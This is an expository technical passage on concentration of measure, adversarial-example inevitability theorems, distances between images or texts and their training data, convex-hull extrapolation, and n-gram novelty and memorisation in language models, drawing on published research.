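The second fact follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the special case of McDiarmid's in which f is a sum of n independent terms between 0 and 1. The distance from a random string to one fixed string is the number of mismatched bits. Each bit mismatches with probability 1/2, so the mean distance is 5,000. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a much smaller distance. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* states a two-sided version, but we need only the lower side. The probability of a distance of 4,690 or less is at most e^(−2 · 310²/10000), or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that at least one of a million strings is this close is at most a million times as large, or about 0.45%.

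The two facts are compatible because half of the strings and a million strings are very different amounts. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ strings in total. If A contains a share μ of them, the argument above gives

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}$$

If A contains 1% of all strings, the mean distance to A is at most 152 flips. If A contains a million strings, the bound rises to about 5,881, which is useless because the mean distance to even a single string is 5,000. Concentration of measure gives no reason to expect a training set to be close to anything unless it contains a substantial share of all possible inputs. Getting half of all strings within 200 flips of the training set would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ training strings.

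One flip changes a string's distance to the training set by at most 1, so this distance concentrates too. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* uses this fact to explain why distances to the nearest data point cluster around their median. The typical distance is small if the set holds half of all strings, but if it holds a million, the typical distance is in the thousands and nearly every string is about equally far from the set.

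### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Concentration of measure suggests that such inputs must exist, because a classifier's mistakes can fill a much larger share of the input space than its training examples do.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) made this argument for any concentrated space, where A is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If A has enough probability, at least half of all inputs are close to it, and applying concentration a second time extends this to nearly all inputs. For inputs of 10,000 random bits and an error rate of 1%, the inequalities above imply that the mean distance to an error is at most 152 flips, and that 99% of inputs are within 304 flips of an error, or about 3% of the bits. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018)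 had already studied a special case in which most points on a high-dimensional sphere were correctly classified but close to an error.

The result requires an assumption about the data, but none about how the classifier works. For Hamming distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that the inputs come from a product distribution, meaning that their coordinates are independent. An adversary then needs to change only on the order of √n of the n coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that, for product distributions, an algorithm can find such changes in polynomial time, without searching through all possible changes.

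Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced independence with a limit on how concentrated each class can be. Their inputs are images in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Each class c has a probability density that never exceeds U_c, where U_c = 1 means that the class is uniform over the cube. Choose a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

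$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The proof again starts from a large set, the images with other labels. They fill at least half of the cube, so all but a tiny volume of the cube lies within ε of them. The fraction in the formula bounds that remaining volume, and a class with density at most U_c can put at most U_c times as much probability there. With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee covers 99.97% of the class. The formula does not include the number of dimensions n, but the cube's diameter grows as √n, so a fixed ε shrinks relative to the diameter as n increases.

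The choice of metric matters here too. Shafahi and colleagues get the same formula for the maximum norm, where only ε below 1 is of interest. At ε = 8/255, the formula is negative even for U_c = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Their tighter version gives about 53% for a uniform class whose label fills half the cube, but the classifier already mislabels 50% of that class before anyone alters an image.

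The most serious objection concerns U_c. At ε = 10, a distance Shafahi and colleagues use in their own illustrations, the Euclidean theorem guarantees adversarial examples for 99% of a class as long as U_c is below about 10²⁷². Densities in thousands of dimensions can easily exceed this limit. Suppose one class consists of dark images, with all 3,072 values uniform between 0 and 0.2, and the other of bright images, with all values uniform between 0.8 and 1. Each class has a density of 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 labels every such image correctly, and changing its answer requires a Euclidean change of at least 0.3√3072, or about 16.6, so no image in either class has an adversarial example within a distance of 10.

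*Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) notes that product distributions guarantee concentration in high dimensions and that some dependent distributions do not. In an extreme case, a source produces only two strings of 10,000 bits, all zeros and all ones, with equal probability. The all-zeros string then holds half of the probability, and the other half is 10,000 bit flips away. Real photographs are less extreme than this, but their pixels are far from independent.

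Mahloujifar and colleagues left whether natural images are concentrated to future work, but they pointed out a way the theorems could still apply to images. Suppose a smooth function generates the images from a concentrated source, such as random Gaussian vectors. A small change to the vector then produces a small change in the image, so nearby errors in the source become nearby errors among the images. This argument relies on an assumption about the generator rather than the pixels, and the strength of its conclusion depends on how much the generator can magnify a small change.

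Shafahi and colleagues tested how dimension affects robustness by enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier is vulnerable at distance ε on the original images, every classifier is vulnerable at bε on the enlarged ones, with the same probability. Euclidean distances between the images also grow by a factor of b, so the added dimensions don't change the best achievable robustness relative to those distances. They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, whether or not they had been trained on adversarial examples.

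"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" attributes this partly to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out, with a lower U_c. The experiment supports the claim that dimension alone doesn't explain vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence about U_c, which the paper did not measure. The two datasets also differ in many other ways. The paper acknowledges that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and it calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the metric and the strength of the adversary.

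A classifier could also avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" for most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues note that the regions with ordinary labels could then be very small, so an altered image might never reach one with the wrong label. An adversary could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but wouldn't cause a wrong label.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same mathematics to convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. It uses concentration on the group of rotations to study these networks when their weights are random. Training changes the weights, so a result about random networks doesn't necessarily apply to trained ones.

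## How far can an image be from a set of training images?

An ordinary colour image file stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each at one of 256 levels. The d = 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, different images. Because this space is finite, an image's distance from a training set has a maximum under any metric. In theorems, researchers usually rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1 and allow every real number in between, which turns the space of images into the box [0, 1]ᵈ.

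Every point in the box is close to an image that can be stored. Neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, so rounding changes each value by at most 1/510. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3072 values, rounding moves the point a Euclidean distance of at most √3072/510, or about 0.11.

The Euclidean diameter of the box is √d, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. This is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 values. Since distances grow with image size, it can help to divide them by √d. This gives the root-mean-square difference per value, which is always between 0 and 1.

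### Corner images and noise

Some images in the box are far from the whole training set, whatever the training images show. A corner image is one in which every value is 0 or 1, so that each pixel is black, white or one of six pure colours. Pick a corner c at random by tossing a fair coin for each value, and let x be any training image. The squared distance between them is the sum of (cᵢ − xᵢ)² over all values, and each term has the mean

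$$\tfrac12 x_i^2 + \tfrac12(1-x_i)^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(x_i-\tfrac12\right)^2 \ge \tfrac14$$

The mean squared distance is therefore at least 3072/4 = 768. The terms are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the squared distance falls 130 or more below its mean with probability at most e^(−2 · 130²/3072), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that this happens for at least one of the 50,000 training images is therefore less than 0.84. Since this is less than 1, some corner image has a squared distance of more than 638, and so a distance of more than 25.2, from every training image.

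This bound can be improved. The two possible values of a term differ by |1 − 2xᵢ|, which is small when xᵢ is close to 1/2. A training image can make its distance to a random corner more variable only by moving away from mid-grey, and that also raises its mean distance. With the exact ranges in Hoeffding's inequality, the same argument shows that for N training images, some corner has a squared distance from the training set S of at least about

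$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\ln N}{2}$$

For CIFAR-10, this bound is about 27.6. A single mid-grey image has a covering radius of √3072/2, or about 27.7, so 50,000 training images can hardly improve on it, just as with the maximum norm. A billion training images would reduce the bound only to about 27.5. For a million training images of 224 × 224 pixels, the bound is about 194.

Uniform noise, with every value drawn independently between 0 and 1, shows how far *most* images in the box are from a given image. The mean squared difference between a noise value and a fixed value xᵢ is 1/12 + (xᵢ − 1/2)², which lies between 1/12 and 1/3. The root-mean-square distance from this noise to a fixed CIFAR-10-sized image is therefore between √(3072/12) = 16, for a mid-grey image, and √(3072/3) = 32, for an image at a corner of the box. At 224 × 224 pixels, these limits are 112 and 224. By the volume argument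 used earlier for the maximum norm, fewer than one in 10³⁸ noise images of CIFAR-10's size lie within a distance of 13 of any training image.

### Distances between real images

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured Euclidean distances between CIFAR-10 training images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the closest pair is 2.7 apart, the average pair 19.0 and the most distant pair 53.4. The last figure is 96% of the diameter of the box, so the training set already contains two images almost as far apart as an all-black image and an all-white one.

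The average distance doesn't separate photographs from noise well. Given how spread out the training images are, the root-mean-square distance from uniform noise to a random training image is at least about 21, not much more than the 19.0 between two photographs. The nearest distances differ far more. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million small pictures from the web. According to *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), nearly 14 million of these lie within 7.84 of one of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Uniform noise is essentially never that close to any of them.

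Images with different labels are some distance apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distances between differently labelled images in four datasets, using the maximum norm. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. So for any two training images with different labels, some colour value differs by at least 54 of the 255 steps. Experiments on adversarial examples typically allow a change of 8 steps. The two distances are 0.737 and 0.812 for the digits of MNIST, and 0.094 and 0.110 for the house numbers of SVHN after Yang and colleagues removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

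These distances bear on whether adversarial examples are avoidable. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest possible image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues prove from this that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, over three times the usual size of an attack. However, the theorem concerns every image a class can produce, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and argue that closer pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

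The smallest distance can also be a poor guide to the typical one. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) rejects the maximum norm for comparing images because nearly every pair has at least one very different pixel, which alone brings the distance close to 1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest Euclidean distance of 3.61 between classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is less than a fifth of the average distance between two training images.

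Images of the same class can be far apart even when the classes are separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be well separated from every other class and still be closer to an image of another class than to any of its own. For example, the nearest neighbour of a dark photograph of a cat may be a dark photograph of a ship.

### Which image is nearest depends on the metric

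Suppose an image the size of those in CIFAR-10 consists of vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, with brightnesses that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. We can compare it with three altered versions. The first is blurred until the stripes merge into uniform grey. The second is shifted one pixel to the right, with the last column moved to the left edge. The third is 0.15 brighter everywhere.

Besides Euclidean distance, we can compare the images by structural similarity, or SSIM, which looks at small windows of two images x and y. With μ for the mean brightness in a window, σ² for the variance and σₓᵧ for the covariance, it is

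$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

averaged over the windows. Identical images score 1. With the usual constants, c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009, and windows eight pixels wide, the results are as follows.

| Change to the striped image | Euclidean distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred to uniform grey | 5.5 | 0.08 |
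| Shifted by one pixel | 7.8 | 0.04 |
| Brightened by 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.97 |

Of the three images, the grey one is nearest to the original in Euclidean distance, although it has lost all the stripes. The brightened image is the farthest, even though its stripes are intact. Under SSIM, the brightened image is by far the most similar to the original, but the shifted image still ranks below the grey one. A person would probably find the shifted image the hardest to tell from the original.

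Fine stripes are an extreme case, since the same shift moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 2.8 if the stripes are 16 pixels wide. But small shifts matter for photographs too. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes an experiment that moved a 28 × 28 pixel window diagonally across larger images. The pictures looked almost the same, but a shift of two pixels was enough to give an image a different nearest neighbour in the training set. The paper adds that this becomes more likely as the dataset grows, and cites Wang and Bovik (2009) for the general point that barely visible changes can produce large Euclidean distances.

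The stripes also help explain why *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* found almost no near-duplicates among the Tiny Images within 7.84 of a CIFAR-10 test image, though earlier work had discarded all of these images as near-duplicates. Many were close to a single colour. A flat image has no details that could differ from those of another picture, so it is fairly near to many pictures it doesn't resemble. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021), the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the training data in pixel space are mostly white or mostly black. Euclidean distance between images therefore largely reflects their brightness and contrast.

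Learned perceptual distances are designed to match human judgement better. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It runs both images through a network already trained for another task, such as classification, and compares the features in the network's inner layers. A smaller model, fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike, turns the differences into a single number. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that deep features predicted such judgements much better than SSIM and other simple formulas. This held for several network designs, and even for networks trained without labels.

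*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether the deep network is essential and proposes a distance based on linear prediction instead. It also cites evidence that features from better classifiers can produce worse perceptual distances. So there is no single learned distance that improves along with the networks, and how LPIPS would rank the three striped images depends on the network it uses.

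Researchers combine these measures. The self-training paper removed every Tiny Image within a Euclidean distance of 3.0 from a test image, since most of these were duplicates. Between 3.0 and 7.84, it removed only the images that were duplicates by both LPIPS and SSIM. The paper found these two measures more reliable than Euclidean distance in this range, but far too slow for searching the whole collection.

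### Do test images lie outside the training data?

People often say that a model interpolates between its training examples when it succeeds and extrapolates beyond them when it fails. One way to make this distinction precise is to use the convex hull of the training set. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the training images, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as the case where a new input lies in the hull, and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* used the same definition in 2020.

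Under this definition, extrapolation is almost unavoidable. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull tends to 1 or to 0, depending on whether N is above or below

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For d = 100, this is about 10¹³ points, and for d = 3,072 it is about 10⁴⁵⁹. Images are not drawn uniformly from a ball, so these figures only indicate the scale. The reason, as the REx paper explains, is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its boundary, where a new point can easily fall outside the hull of the old ones. This happens even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

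Balestriero and colleagues show that the low intrinsic dimension of images is not enough to put new images inside the convex hull of the training images. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but no point on it lies in the convex hull of other points on it. The chance that a new image falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and even a curve can require a subspace with thousands of dimensions.

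Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using central patches or shrunken copies with up to 147 values. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of values grew, and was negligible well before the images reached full size. The same happened with the inner features of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull. With 20 the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero. Since such networks still classify well, they conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull does little to predict how a model will perform.

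Yousefzadeh, who had examined the same question earlier that year, asked how far outside the hull the test images are. To find the nearest point of the hull to a test image x, he solved

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|x - \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_l x_l\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \alpha_l \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_l = 1$$

where x₁ to x_N are the training images. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull. For CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh and Mollick give distances between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter, with a mean of 10%, or about 5.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. All training images belong to the hull, so a test image's distance from the nearest one is at least as large. The farthest test image is therefore at least 13.7 from the training set, a little over half the distance that the corner argument guarantees for some image in the box.

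Random data lie much farther from the hull than test images do. Yousefzadeh writes that shuffling the pixel values of all the images makes the distances to the hull "orders of magnitude larger". The average distance can grow only about tenfold, because no two images in the box are more than 55.4 apart. But the comparison still supports his main point that test images are close to the hull by the standards of the input space.

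Moving an image a short distance to the hull can make it much harder to classify. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with their nearest points in the hull, a network's accuracy fell from over 90% to 33%. The images moved by 5.3 units on average. Brightening an image by 0.15 moves it further, by 8.3 units, but leaves the object easy to recognise. The nearest point in the hull is a blend of training images (26 of them in one example), and the blending removes the details that identify the object. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as the distance.

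Both sides agree that test images lie outside the hull, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) repeats that this holds even for 64 features, but they draw different conclusions. Balestriero and colleagues regard the hull as a poor guide to performance. Yousefzadeh and Mollick keep the term "extrapolation" but restrict it to images within the scope of the training set, such as new photographs of the same kinds of objects. They argue that the extent of extrapolation is informative, and compare CIFAR-10 with a set of credit records on which deep networks have no advantage over simple models. Only 54% of the credit test records lie outside the hull, at an average distance of 1.5% of its diameter. This comparison is weak evidence that the extent of extrapolation is related to performance, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

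Hull membership also measures something different from the covering radius, which is based on distance to the nearest training image. If the training set is one black and one white image, a mid-grey image lies inside the hull but is 27.7 from both. A training image with one pixel slightly altered may lie outside the hull, even though it is almost identical to the original. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that once there are more dimensions than training points, almost every new point falls outside the hull, so the test no longer distinguishes one input from another.

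### How similar are test images to the training set?

Some test images are very close to the training set because they are copies of training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network's features to find the nearest training image for each CIFAR test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the training or test set. Most were the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale. One network had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set and 5.3% on the whole test set. Replacing the duplicates with new images raised error rates by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and hardly changed the ranking of the networks.

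Larger training sets bring the nearest neighbour closer, even when they contain no copies, because they fill the space more densely. To test whether a generative model has memorised its training data, *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) compares each generated sample's distance to the nearest training example with its distance to the nearest held-out example. It controls for the sizes of the two sets, since the larger one would otherwise tend to look closer even if the model had copied nothing.

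The same problem arises with models trained on images from the web. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting description. It does well on collections such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the objects in ImageNet. These drawings are unlike ImageNet's photographs, but the web contains many drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a web collection used to train CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

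The similarity measure was the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors that a CLIP model assigns to two images. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, so two images can't be arbitrarily far apart by this measure, whatever the input space. One minus the cosine isn't strictly a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is about 0.29 between neighboring vectors but 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. The angle itself satisfies the triangle inequality.

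CLIP was more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when their nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1. To find out whether this explained CLIP's success, Mayilvahanan and colleagues combined a reduced version of LAION with ImageNet's training set. They then removed every image more similar to some test sketch than that sketch's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. Each sketch then had the same nearest-neighbour similarity as in ImageNet, but the training set was more than a hundred times larger.

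The removal took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. So two training sets can be equally far from every test image and still produce very different results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) had similarly found that removing exact and near copies of training images from the test sets barely affected its results, although its training collection contained some 300 million images.

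The experiment does not show how CLIP would perform if it were trained without drawings, because removing the closest sketches of dogs leaves other sketches of dogs, and of cats, in the training set. The experiment also relies on a CLIP model to decide which images are similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that a fairer test would remove the whole domain of sketches, but that its borders are unclear, since a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed object might count as a sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses classifiers to try to divide LAION into natural images and renditions, then trains CLIP on the parts.

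## How far can a text be from the texts a model was trained on?

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a vocabulary as a finite, non-empty set of symbols and a string as any finite sequence of them. There is no limit on how long a string can be, so there are infinitely many strings.

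The number of these strings a model can receive depends on its context length L, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and L is 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, fewer than the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. A longer context increases this number but keeps it finite, so under any metric, the distance from these inputs to the training set has a maximum.

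Theorems about language models often drop the length limit and allow every finite string. Only some metrics on this larger space allow texts arbitrarily far from the training set, and under those metrics, such texts must be arbitrarily long. There are only finitely many texts of up to a million tokens, so one of them is the farthest from the training set, and any text farther away has more than a million tokens. The same argument works for any other length.

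### Five distances between texts

Relative Hamming distance is the Hamming distance between two texts of equal length, divided by that length. Both distances compare texts position by position, so a small shift can make similar texts look unrelated, as it did with the striped images. If we move the first token of a text to the end, nearly every position may hold a different token. Edit distance stays small, because one deletion and one insertion undo the change.

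The common-prefix distance between two different texts is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of tokens they share before they first differ. Texts with different first tokens are at distance 1, and texts that share exactly ten opening tokens are at distance 1/1024. A text's distance from the training set therefore depends only on how it begins. Suppose the training set consists of 10¹³ windows of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens, so at least 92% of them don't appear at the start of any window. A text that begins with one of these sequences is at least 1/4 away from the training set, even if the rest of it is ordinary.

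Under both edit distance and common-prefix distance, a sequence of finite texts converges to a finite text only if it is eventually constant. The two metrics therefore give the same topology, but only edit distance is unbounded. If we add the infinite texts, the space is compact under common-prefix distance, so every metric that gives this topology is bounded.

Embedding distance compares texts by content. A network φ turns each text into a vector, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, use it to define how novel a generated text y is relative to a training corpus 𝒞:

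$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - \cos(\varphi(y), \varphi(d))\right)$$

This is the distance from y to the training set, measured by embedding distance, and it never exceeds 2. Embedding distance is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality and can be zero for two different texts if φ gives them the same vector.

| Distance | Largest value for texts of up to L tokens | Largest value for all finite texts | Effect of moving the first of n tokens to the end |
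|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming (equal lengths only) | L | No limit | Up to n |
| Relative Hamming (equal lengths only) | 1 | 1 | Up to 1 |
| Edit | L | No limit | At most 2 |
| Common-prefix | 1 | 1 | 1 if the first two tokens differ |
| Embedding | At most 2 | At most 2 | Depends on the network φ |

### Edit distance and length

An insertion makes a text one token longer, a deletion makes it one token shorter, and a substitution leaves its length unchanged. Turning a text x into a text y therefore takes at least as many edits as the difference between their lengths, |x| and |y|. It never takes more edits than the longer text has tokens, because we can substitute tokens until the shorter text runs out and then insert or delete the rest. So

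$$\big|\,|x|-|y|\,\big| \le d(x,y) \le \max(|x|,|y|)$$

Let m be the length of the shortest training text and M the length of the longest. Applying the inequality to the training set S gives

$$|x| - M \le d(x,S) \le \max(|x|, m)$$

The lower bound shows that a text can be as far from S as we like if it is long enough. Length is the only way to get arbitrarily far, because the upper bound limits the distance from S of a text with at least m tokens to the text's own length. For example, if the training texts have between 10 and 1,000 tokens, a text of 5,000 tokens is between 4,000 and 5,000 edits from the nearest one.

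A text can be a large edit distance from the training texts and still have familiar content. If we repeat a 1,000-token training text 100 times, the result is at least 99,000 edits from every training text, but only the joins between copies are new.

### Most possible texts are far from the training data

If we fix the length, we can ask how far a typical sequence of tokens is from the training data. Take a text of 1,000 tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. A training corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains at most 10¹³ windows of this length, one starting at each token. The text matches a given window at seven or more positions with a probability of at most

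$$\binom{1000}{7}\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^7 \approx 2.5\times10^{-16}$$

because there are $\binom{1000}{7}$ ways to choose the seven positions. The probability that this happens for at least one window is at most 10¹³ times as large, or about 0.25%. So with a probability of over 99%, the random text differs from every training window in at least 994 of its 1,000 positions. The windows overlap heavily, but adding up their probabilities doesn't require them to be independent.

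The same calculation for six matches gives 0.88. Since this is still less than 1, some text differs from every window in at least 995 positions. A single training window has a covering radius of 1,000 under Hamming distance, so 10¹³ windows reduce it by at most 5.

Allowing for shifts changes little. If e edits turn a training window into the random text, at least 1,000 − e tokens survive in their original order. For the two to share 23 tokens in the same order, we need to choose 23 positions in each, so the probability is at most

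$$\binom{1000}{23}^2\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{23} \approx 7.5\times10^{-16}$$

This adds up to about 0.75% over all 10¹³ windows, so there is a more than 99% chance that the random text is at least 978 edits from every window.

These results, like those for uniform noise in the box of images, concern inputs that people rarely send. A sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary is a jumble of word fragments, code symbols and characters from many scripts.

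### How much do real texts overlap with training data?

Researchers usually compare real texts with training data by counting n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens or words. In test text from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, 6% of two-word runs and 31% of three-word runs were absent from the training text, according to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021).

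Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the comparison with the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They took up to the first 1,000 tokens of each of 500 documents that people wrote after the Pile was collected. Only 5% of the 2-token runs were absent from the Pile, but 98% of the 10-token runs and essentially all of the 100-token runs were. For each token, they also measured the longest run ending there that occurs in the Pile. These runs averaged 4.74 tokens, and the longest was 66.

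A random 1,000-token text has only about a 0.16% chance of sharing even one run of four tokens with a corpus of 10¹³ tokens. Short phrases in human writing are far more likely to appear in such a corpus, but longer passages are almost always new. The change happens over just a few tokens. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) considers only runs of four to six tokens, because almost all shorter runs occur in the training data and very few longer ones do.

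Overlap also gives a lower bound on edit distance. Suppose that a text has n tokens and that its longest run in common with the corpus has ℓ tokens. If e edits turn a training text into it, the tokens that survive form at most e + 1 unbroken runs, each with at most ℓ tokens, and the edits supply at most e other tokens. So n ≤ e + (e + 1)ℓ, which gives

$$e \ge \frac{n-\ell}{\ell+1}$$

If the longest run of tokens that a 1,000-token document shares with any training text is 66 tokens, the document is at least 14 edits from every training text. If the longest shared run is nine tokens, it is at least 100 edits away. The true distances are probably much larger, because the runs in a document may come from many different training texts.

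A short text can occur in full in the training data, which puts it at distance zero. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched for 2,000 everyday English sentences in Dolma 3, a corpus of about six trillion tokens, and found 826 in full. In Common Pile, which has about 464 billion tokens, they found 358. None of the prompts they kept occurred in full in the training data, but these prompts still matched runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average and 49 tokens at most.

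Held-out text from the same collection as the training data can be misleadingly close to it. Merrill and colleagues found that 25% of documents in the Pile's validation set shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% occurred there in full. They attribute this to duplicated material, so they used newer documents instead. The duplicate images in CIFAR cause the same problem.

A model's output also becomes part of its input, because the model adds each token it generates to the text before predicting the next one. This can bring the input closer to the training data than new human writing is. For Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, 93% of generated 10-token runs were new, compared with 98% for the human documents. OLMo 3 32B, which was trained on Dolma 3, is a more extreme case. When Barmina and colleagues ran it without a prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a run of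 at least 50 tokens from the corpus. Most of the long matches they inspected were code and coding exercises.

Counting n-grams misses paraphrases, which may share no long run of words with the original, so Davydov and colleagues argue for using embedding distance instead. But they found that raw similarity scores aren't comparable between texts of different lengths or subjects, because the search for similar passages is biased towards shorter documents and information near the start of a document. So they divided each score by the median score of unseen human-written texts of the same kind and length. Even then, a nonsensical output can count as highly novel because nothing like it occurs in the corpus. To separate novelty from error, they restricted part of their analysis to outputs that passed a correctness check.

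### Vectors that no text produces

A language model first replaces each token in a text with a vector called the token's embedding. These vectors lie in a continuous space, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens supplies only 50,000 of them, so texts of n tokens at fixed positions can produce only 50,000ⁿ different sequences of vectors. The embeddings are isolated points, and no text can produce the vectors between them.

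Most of the embedding space is also far from every token's embedding. Suppose there are 50,000 token embeddings, each with 1,000 coordinates between 0 and 1. By the volume argument for the cube, at most 50,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, or less than 0.01%, lies within 0.49 of at least one embedding in the maximum norm. Rounding a random point to the nearest token would therefore nearly always change at least one coordinate by more than 0.49. By comparison, rounding an image's brightness values, also scaled from 0 to 1, to the nearest storable level changes each value by at most 1/510.

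A theorem about all real vectors can thus be true of the network's arithmetic but have little bearing on texts. For example, multiplying an embedding by a million gives a vector far from all training embeddings. No user can produce that vector by typing, although someone with access to the network's code can feed it in directly.

### Longer texts than those in training

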